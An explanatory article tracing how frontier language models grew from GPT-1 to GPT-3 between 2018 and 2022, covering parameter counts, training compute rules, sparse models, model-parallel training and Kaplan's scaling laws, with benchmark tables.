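# The growth of frontier language models from 2018 to 2022: parameters, training compute and forecasts

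## What parameters, training compute and few-shot learning are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Between 2018 and 2022, the parameter count of the largest models grew more than a thousandfold. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, and its GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. Parameter counts became a common rough measure of progress, and forecasters extrapolated their growth.

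A model also depends heavily on how much text it is trained on and on its training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training. People often confuse training compute with size, but models of the same size can differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more.

### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI models trained with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

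Training uses existing text, so the token that actually comes next is always known. The model's error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The error is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have an error of 10.8 every time. The average of these errors is the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 3 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. No model reaches a loss of zero on new text, because human writing is not fully predictable.

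After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss slightly, and moves it a little that way. For GPT-3 this happened roughly 100,000 times, with up to 3.2 million tokens in a batch. The model is not taught grammar, geography or arithmetic directly, and picks up whatever it does of them because they help to predict the next token.

### The transformer and where its parameters sit

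GPT-3 and the other models in this history are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions, so that a pronoun can be linked to the noun it stands for. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's list separately.

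Parameters are the entries of the tables that a language model multiplies by the lists of numbers representing its tokens. For a model of width d, the attention part of one layer holds about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward part about 8d², so two-thirds of the parameters in the layers are feed-forward. The model's size is therefore roughly 12 × layers × width². *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, for which the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. Adding the embedding table, which holds one list for each token in the vocabulary and one for each position in the input, brings the total to 174.6 billion, the unrounded figure in the paper's appendix.

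The embedding table holds a negligible share of the parameters in the full GPT-3 model, but about a third of those in the smallest version, which has 125 million. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of their parameter counts, while the later Chinchilla study included it. Counts of small models are therefore not always comparable.

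Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward parameters work like a lookup memory. Half of them detect patterns in the text, and the other half raise the probability of tokens that tend to follow. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 pattern detectors in a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every detector. One detector responded to text about television shows, another to phrases that end in a range of times. However, the detectors do not each hold one fact. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual detector. The model was small by later standards, so these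 findings may not fully apply to GPT-3.

### What a parameter count tells you

A model's parameter count can be used to calculate how much memory it needs. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics chip of its time could hold. The count also gives the computation needed to run a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token.

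The number of parameters also limits how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to memorise, and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

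These figures are upper limits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that storing 2 bits per parameter takes a thousand exposures to each fact, and that capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter with a hundred. GPT-3's training covered its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of its filtered web text. Popular facts recur across the web, but the model probably came nowhere near its limit for obscure ones.

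Still, real models do tend to recall more facts as they get larger. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions, many of them very obscure. The share of correct answers rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size. An estimate of any one model's size from its score can be off by a factor of three either way, and the study is the work of a single author. But the finding makes sense, because a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a provincial museum, by reasoning.

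### What it leaves out

A model's general skill does not depend only on its parameter count. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025). The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) gives the model's score as 69% and attributes its performance to the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text.

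The parameter count also doesn't measure how much training a model had. Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as GPT-3. That is nearly 900 tokens per parameter, against fewer than two for GPT-3. Two models in OpenAI's appendix took almost the same amount of arithmetic to train, though one of the smaller GPT-3 models had 2.65 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model, had 355 million parameters and saw 2 trillion.

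Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, chose parameter counts for one of its first datasets partly because they were easy to find. Its *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* acknowledges that training compute and training dataset size are arguably better indicators of progress.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and for a dense transformer there is a simple rule:

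training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Running the model forward on one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as described earlier. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. For each layer, it computes how the loss changes with the layer's parameters and how it changes with the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to repeat the calculation for the preceding layer. Each of these two computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

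For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, which they calculated with the same rule and the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. The match shows that OpenAI itself uses the rule, but it doesn't show whether the chips actually did that much work.

The rule ignores the comparisons between positions that attention makes, which grow with the length of the input. For GPT-3's maximum input of 2,048 tokens, these comparisons take about 5 billion FLOP per token by the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, compared with 350 billion for the rest, so leaving them out hardly matters. It would matter for a small model with a long input. The rule also covers only the final training run, not failed runs or earlier experiments.

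Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes an independent method, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. That fraction is the most uncertain term. Epoch AI suggests 0.3 for large language models with no published figure, and the published figures it collected for large models range from about 0.25 to above 0.6. An estimate made this way can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it's often the only option for models whose developers said nothing about the training text.

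Some papers give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### Total and active parameters

The rule assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can get bigger without needing more compute to run. For example, Google's GLaM (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *GLaM*) replaces the single feed-forward part in every other layer with 64 alternatives, called experts. A small gating network picks two of the 64 for each token. The other 62 are not used for that token, though they may be used for the next one.

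GLaM therefore has two parameter counts: 1.2 trillion in total and 96.6 billion active, meaning those used to process any given token. Du and colleagues list both numbers for a range of models, and the gap is very large for two earlier sparse models from Google, GShard-M4 and Switch-C.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
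| GLaM (sparse) | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| GShard-M4 (sparse) | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Switch-C (sparse) | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |

For GLaM, the compute rule gives the right answer with the active parameter count rather than the total. The total gives 7.2 trillion FLOP per training token, seven times the figure for GPT-3, while the active count gives 0.58 trillion, a little over half of GPT-3's. Du and colleagues report 180 billion FLOP per token for running GLaM and 350 billion for GPT-3, which is about the same ratio as the active count gives.

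Total parameters still matter for memory, since all the experts must be stored, and they seem to matter for knowledge too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that sparse models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in knowledge storage capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters per token. Among the sparse models Li tested, total parameters predicted factual recall clearly better than active ones did. So a trillion-parameter sparse model can store a very large number of facts yet take little compute to train, and it makes little sense to rank it against GPT-3 on one list. That's why *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's yearly survey, introduced GPT-3 as the largest known *dense* language model.

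### Few-shot prompting, zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning

Until about 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. This typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, each labeled with the correct answer. The extra training changes the model's parameters and specializes it for the task. Fine-tuning works well, but each new task needs a new dataset and another round of training.

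Prompting leaves the parameters alone. The user writes the task into the input and lets the model continue the text. Here is a made-up prompt:

```
Rewrite the date.
3 March 1998 -> 1998-03-03
17 July 2004 -> 2004-07-17
9 May 2011 ->
```

A model that predicts text well should continue with 2011-05-09, because that plausibly comes next. The prompt is few-shot, since it contains a few worked examples. With one example it would be one-shot. Without the two middle lines it would be zero-shot, and the model would have only the instruction, which doesn't specify the format. Zero-shot prompts are often ambiguous in this way, and examples help clear that up. The examples have to fit into the model's input, so few-shot prompts for GPT-3 usually held 10 to 100 of them.

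The phrase "few-shot learning" is slightly misleading, since the model keeps nothing from the prompt afterwards. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. With the date prompt above, it is almost certainly recognising a task.

Few-shot prompting belongs in a history of model size because larger models seemed to be better at it. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and averaged each one's accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose with size for every kind of prompt, and it rose fastest for few-shot prompts. They warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. But if it was roughly right, a larger model could do with a handful of examples what used to take a dataset, which gave labs a reason beyond lower loss to build one.

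### Which models count as frontier

A frontier model is one of the largest or most capable general language models of its date. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters were a record in 2019, but a year later OpenAI was training models of that size only for comparison with GPT-3. The definition excludes the largest model of any kind in Epoch AI's dataset, a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, because it doesn't write text. The definition also includes smaller models that outperform larger ones.

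From 2018 to 2022 developers mostly published the sizes of their largest models, so the record is fairly complete. By 2026 the leading companies with closed models no longer disclosed parameter counts, and outsiders had to infer them from prices, speeds or, as Li did, the number of obscure facts a model gets right.

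## GPT-1 to Turing-NLG: 117 million to 17 billion parameters, 2018 to early 2020

Twenty months after OpenAI released GPT-1, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, about 145 times as many as GPT-1. Four other models came between them, each larger than the one before.

The companies had different aims. OpenAI wanted a general model that could learn many tasks from raw text. Google built BERT to do better on standard language tests, and developed T5 through a large comparison of training methods. NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chips (GPUs) that most labs train on, used Megatron-LM to show how to train a model too big for one chip. Microsoft wanted to add summarising and question answering to products such as Office.

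| Model | Builder and date | Largest version | Training text | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 books | after fine-tuning |
| BERT | Google, October 2018 | 340 million | books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | after fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | zero-shot |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA, September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB of web pages, news, stories and Wikipedia | zero-shot |
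| T5 | Google, October 2019 | 11 billion | about 750 GB of web pages | after fine-tuning |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, February 2020 | 17 billion | same kind as Megatron-LM | both |

### Why pretraining made size pay

Before 2018, developers often trained a separate network for each language task, on examples that people had labelled by hand. These examples were scarce. RTE, for instance, a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, has about 2,500. A network with a hundred million parameters can memorise that many without learning anything general, so making networks larger helped little.

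Pretraining gets around the shortage of labelled examples by first teaching the network to predict text, which needs no labels. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained GPT-1 on unpublished novels, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, adding little more than a small output layer. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests. Without pretraining, the same network's average score over eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Even with pretraining, GPT-1 scored 56% on the RTE test, below the 62% of an older kind of network.

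In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 uses only the words to the left. This works well for tests of understanding but makes BERT poorly suited to writing text, where there are no words yet on the right. The researchers gave the smaller version 110 million parameters to match GPT-1 in size. It averaged 79.6 on the same eight tests, against 75.1 for GPT-1, and the 340-million version reached 82.1. So a better method and more text raised the average by 4.5 points at roughly the same size, and tripling the size added another 2.5.

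In a side experiment that matters more for this history, Devlin and colleagues trained six versions of BERT, from 3 layers up to 24, and the larger ones did better on every test they reported. Even on a paraphrase test with only 3,600 labelled examples, the score rose from 79.8 to 87.8. They hypothesized that a small dataset is enough because almost all of a pretrained model's parameters start fine-tuning with useful values, and only the few in the new output layer start from random numbers.

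However, other researchers found that BERT got worse when they enlarged it to 1.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA's team traced the problem to the order of two operations inside each layer. After they changed the order, their 1.3-billion-parameter version outperformed the 336-million one, and a 3.9-billion version did better still.

### What GPT-2 did zero-shot

OpenAI next tested whether a language model could perform tasks without fine-tuning. Web pages contain many unintended demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it. A model that predicts such pages well has to learn something about translating. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues collected the pages behind 45 million links posted on Reddit that had received at least three net upvotes. They left out Wikipedia, because many tests draw on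 it, and trained four models on the rest.

The table gives zero-shot results on three tests. LAMBADA measures how often a model predicts the last word of a passage, where the passages were chosen so that people can guess that word only from the wider context. The other two columns give perplexity, the loss restated as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Parameters, as published | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity |
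|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Best earlier model | 59.2% | 18.3 | 21.8 |

Every increase in size improved the results. The paper describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning a steady gain for each doubling, but on LAMBADA the gain shrank from about 6 points per doubling to 4 and then 3. The LAMBADA scores also rely on a filter that stops the model from answering with very common words. Without it, the largest version's accuracy drops from 63.2% to 52.7%.

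The largest version of GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers on CoQA, a reading comprehension test with questions about a document. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without training on the 127,000 examples they used. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%.

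Other results were weak. On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in predicting text, was about twice that of the best earlier model, probably because the dataset shuffles its sentences and so removes the long context that GPT-2 relies on. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), acknowledged that scores on question answering, summarisation and translation were "far from state-of-the-art". It also said that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and could do badly on technical ones. Some samples described fires burning under water. OpenAI still thought the model wrote well enough to be misused, and at first released only the smallest version.

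OpenAI later said that its original parameter counts for GPT-2 were wrong, and its release timeline lists the two smallest models at 124 million and 355 million. By the formula from the previous section, 12 layers of width 768 have 85 million parameters. GPT-2's embedding table adds 39 million, for a total of 124 million. GPT-1's smaller vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would add only 31 million, for a total close to the published 117 million, so OpenAI may have used the old vocabulary in its original count.

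### Why one processor was not enough

At two bytes per parameter, the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 take up 3 GB. The best GPUs of 2019 had 32 GB of memory, yet Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, report that GPT-2 could not train on one. Training needs memory for much more than the parameters:

- 2 bytes per parameter for the parameters themselves
- 2 bytes for the gradients, which record how the loss changes with each parameter
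- 12 bytes for the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It keeps a more precise copy of each one and two running averages of its gradients, at 4 bytes apiece.

This makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 GB for GPT-2. Training also has to store the results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For GPT-2 with a typical batch, these take another 60 GB, or about 8 GB if most are discarded and recomputed when needed. Even then the total is 32 GB, which leaves no room for anything else.

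Microsoft's post announcing Turing-NLG puts the limit for a single GPU at 1.3 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 8.3 billion parameters needs 133 GB of memory, and one with 17 billion needs 272 GB. The parameters of the 17-billion model alone take up 34 GB, which is too much for a single GPU.

Data parallelism, then the usual way to use many GPUs, sped up training but did not allow models too large for one GPU's memory, because every GPU had to hold a complete copy of the model. Each GPU worked on a different part of the batch, and the GPUs then averaged their gradients.

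### How Megatron-LM splits a layer

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, cut up the layers themselves, so that several GPUs share the work on every token. Their 8.3-billion model has a width of 3,072, and each copy of it occupies eight GPUs. The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies a token's list by one table to get 12,288 intermediate numbers, applies a simple function to each of these, and multiplies the result by a second table to get back to 3,072. Split across eight GPUs, it runs like this:

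1. All eight GPUs start with the same list of 3,072 numbers.
2. Each GPU holds one eighth of the columns of the first table. Multiplying by them gives it 1,536 of the 12,288 intermediate numbers.
3. Each GPU applies the function to its own 1,536 numbers. The function handles one number at a time, so the GPUs don't need to exchange anything.
4. Each GPU multiplies its numbers by the matching eighth of the rows of the second table. This gives a list of the full length, 3,072, but each entry is only part of the sum.
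5. The GPUs add their eight lists together, and all of them hold the finished result.

The direction of the cuts matters. If each GPU held some rows of the first table instead, it would get partial sums of all 12,288 intermediate numbers. The GPUs would have to add these up before step 3, because applying the function to each partial sum and then adding the results gives a different answer from adding first.

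Attention is easier to divide, since a transformer already splits it into several independent "heads". Each GPU takes some of the heads, and the GPUs again add their results at the end. A layer therefore needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. NVIDIA combined this with data parallelism, running 64 groups of eight GPUs that each trained on a different part of the batch. The 512 GPUs ran at about three-quarters of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. By the paper's timings, the full run took about nine days. Each model trained on about 157 billion tokens, which for the largest comes to roughly 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the compute rule.

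As NVIDIA's models grew from 355 million to 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion parameters, their LAMBADA accuracy rose from 45.2% to 61.7% to 66.5%, and their WikiText-103 perplexity fell from 19.3 to 12.8 to 10.8. According to Microsoft, NVIDIA did not use the common-word filter on LAMBADA, so the fair comparison for 66.5% is GPT-2's 52.7%. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and NVIDIA's training text included Wikipedia (minus the test articles). Its 355-million-parameter model scored 19.3, while the GPT-2 of the same size scored 26.4, so some of the improvement over GPT-2 came from the training text rather than the size.

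The method has its own limit because the GPUs exchange data several times per layer, which is fast inside one server but much slower between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with Megatron-LM, each GPU reached less than 5% of its top speed.

### T5 and the problem of comparing scores

A month after Megatron-LM, Google raised the record to 11 billion parameters by splitting a model across Google's own TPU chips. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treated every task as producing output text from input text. To get a translation, the user puts "translate English to German:" before the sentence, and for a classification task, the model writes the name of the category. This let a single model and training procedure handle all of the tasks.

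They also built a new dataset, C4, by cleaning a month's worth of web pages with crude rules. For example, they dropped any page with a curly bracket because it probably contained computer code. The resulting models achieved the best published results on many tests of summarisation, question answering and classification.

Those results came after fine-tuning, as BERT's did. Some of BERT's tests supply hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Comparing such a score with a GPT-2 score shows mostly how much task-specific training each model had, and very little about their sizes.

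Even perplexities can mislead in this way. Shoeybi and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.16 for their 3.9-billion-parameter BERT-style model and 9.27 for their 8.3-billion-parameter GPT-style one. Lower is better, but the smaller model had a much easier task. It filled in hidden words with the text on both sides in view, while the larger model had to predict what comes next.

### ZeRO and Turing-NLG

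Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft took a different approach to the memory problem. Data parallelism is simple and needs little communication, but it wastes memory, because training with 64 copies of a model means storing 64 identical copies of the optimiser state. They designed ZeRO to keep data parallelism while storing only one copy of that state.

In its first stage, ZeRO cuts the optimiser's records into 64 slices and gives one to each GPU. Every GPU still computes gradients for the whole model on its own part of the batch. It then updates only the parameters in its slice and sends the new values to the others. The second stage also slices the gradients, and the third slices the parameters themselves, so GPUs must fetch the parts they lack. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needs 120 GB on each GPU. The three stages reduce this to about 31, 17 and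 2 GB. The first two need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, and the third needs about 50% more.

By this arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues acknowledged that training it could take more than a year on the hardware of the time, so training time was an obstacle as well as memory.

Microsoft trained Turing-NLG using both ZeRO and Megatron-LM's model splitting. With Megatron-LM alone, it would have needed 1,024 GPUs to run 64 copies of the model, each split across 16 GPUs. With ZeRO, it could split each copy across four, which reduced the total to 256. Each GPU then held 4.25 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would have taken 68 GB, twice the GPU's memory. Dividing the optimiser state among the 64 copies is enough to cut this to about 18 GB.

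Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020 as the largest model ever published, and BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) repeated the claim two days later. It trained for the same number of steps as NVIDIA's models, so by the compute rule it took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-3 would take. Microsoft reported that it beat Megatron-LM on both LAMBADA and WikiText-103. After fine-tuning, it could answer a question with a full sentence instead of copying a passage. With a few thousand training examples, it outperformed Microsoft's previous system, which had trained on the full set of up to 100,000. Microsoft took this as evidence that larger pretrained models need fewer labelled examples, but the previous system was a much older type of network, and only a small group of academics got access to Turing-NLG.

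## GPT-3: scaling laws and 175 billion parameters

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced three months earlier. Until then, each new largest model had been at most about six times the size of the previous one. OpenAI had some idea of what to expect from the larger increase, because in January Kaplan and colleagues had published formulas for how a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

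### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. They used WebText2, an extended version of GPT-2's collection of web pages, with about 23 billion tokens. To measure the effect of dataset size, they also trained a model on subsets of the collection, the smallest with 22 million tokens. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or five to six passes through the full collection.

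They then measured the loss when one resource was scarce and the others were plentiful. Each time, the loss followed a power law, so multiplying the resource by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Scarce resource | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
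| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | about 9,000-fold |
| Training text, D tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, C petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | about a million-fold |

In the first row, doubling the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a drop of about 5%. Each further doubling cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion, so ten doublings cut it by 41%. The law gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, if both have unlimited text and train until they stop improving. A loss of 2.30 is the uncertainty of choosing among about ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.60 is that of choosing among about five.

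A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a lab can train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. This only works if other factors have little effect, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a GPT-2-shaped model with 48 narrower layers. Models trained only on WebText2 also improved with size on Wikipedia and books at nearly the same rate as on WebText2 itself.

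*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) offered no theory to explain its laws and acknowledged that this made it hard to know when to trust them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, still treats such laws as local fits, because the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another. GPT-3 would be more than a hundred times larger than the largest model used to fit the 2020 laws.

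### Why the extra compute went into size

The advice that mattered most for GPT-3 was about how to divide a fixed amount of compute. A lab can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as the sum of two terms, where N is the number of parameters and S the number of training steps:

loss ≈ (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

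The first term is the loss the model would reach if training never stopped, and only adding parameters reduces it. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling the training steps cuts the second term by 41%, whereas doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5%.

If a lab makes its model 1% larger and trains it for 1% fewer steps, compute stays the same. The first term falls by about 0.077%, and the second, the penalty for stopping early, rises by about 0.76%. The swap lowers the loss as long as the first term is more than about ten times the second. The lab should therefore keep enlarging the model and shortening training until the second term is a tenth of the first, which means stopping while the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

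Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within about 2% of the value it would reach at convergence. According to their fits, a model 2.7 times larger that stops earlier, at 10% above its converged loss, reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

Repeating the calculation for larger budgets shows that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model is about five times larger and trains on only about twice as many tokens. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" summarized this as "Big models may be more important than big data".

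*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction here, because the exponent for text (0.095) is larger than the exponent for parameters (0.076), which seems to suggest that adding text helps more than adding parameters. But the text exponent comes from training a model on a limited collection of text until it stops improving. It measures how much that model would gain from a larger collection, which is a different question from how long a lab with plenty of text should train.

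GPT-3 fits the rule closely. It took about 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG. Under the rule, a model trained with that much more compute should be 9 times larger and train on a little over twice as many tokens. GPT-3 was 10 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as many. Putting GPT-3's training compute into the published fits gives a best size of roughly 190 or 310 billion parameters, depending on the equation, at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. A model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

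Brown and colleagues write that they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical because of the scaling-law analysis, and they credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with using the laws to guide decisions about model size and data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised the advice on model size and data in 2022, and Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists the switch to the new advice among the reasons later models shrank.

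### Where the laws had to break down

Kaplan and colleagues showed from their own fits that the fits could not hold at every scale. If a lab follows their rule, the number of training tokens grows so slowly that the amount of text eventually limits the loss. Under the law for text, the loss then falls more slowly with compute than under the compute law, so the two predictions cross and contradict each other beyond that point.

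"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a loss of 1.7, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It also conjectured that a transformer at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, so a trillion-parameter model might be close to the best the design could achieve.

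GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, well within the margin of error, so the trend could have broken before GPT-3 finished training. But when Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of models from 100,000 to 175 billion parameters, the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with a slight bend at the top of the curve.

### What OpenAI trained

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each trained on 300 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's rule the small models should have had far fewer, but equal training makes the comparison between sizes cleaner. Compute therefore rises in proportion to size, and the largest model took about 13 times as much as the second largest. The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters matters for some of the results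 below.

GPT-3 had the same architecture as GPT-2, with one main change. In alternate layers, each position uses information only from nearby positions instead of from all the preceding text, which saves computation. To fit the largest model onto the GPUs of a cluster that Microsoft supplied, OpenAI divided each layer among several GPUs, as NVIDIA had done with Megatron-LM, and put different layers on different GPUs.

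The text came from five sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of the collection | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered web pages | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

Brown and colleagues sampled the datasets they thought were better more often than in proportion to their size. A token from WebText2, for example, appeared in training about three times. They accepted that the model might memorise a little of the repeated text in exchange for better training text overall.

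Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, needed the most cleaning. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell raw web pages from a reference set of WebText, Wikipedia and books, and scored each page from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the reference set. Pages were then kept at random, with a probability that rose with the score. The formula in the appendix implies a probability of (2 − score)^−9, so a page that scores 1 always stays, while the chance is 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5 and about 1 in 500 at 0. This random selection lets in a few pages unlike the reference set that a fixed cutoff would exclude. Filtering shrank the archive from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. About 93% of the words in the final training mix were English.

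### Scores that rose steadily with size

All the results here come from prompting, with no fine-tuning. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, while for open questions the model wrote its own answer. The table gives few-shot scores for three tests and the results of an experiment with human readers, described below.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, last word of a passage | TriviaQA, general knowledge | Winogrande, ambiguous pronouns | Readers' accuracy at telling its news articles from real ones |
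|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0% | 7.0% | 51.3% | 76% |
| 350 million | 40.4% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 61% |
| 760 million | 63.2% | 26.5% | 57.5% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.0% | 32.1% | 59.1% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 78.1% | 42.3% | 62.6% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 79.1% | 51.6% | 67.4% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 81.3% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 86.4% | 71.2% | 77.7% | 52% |

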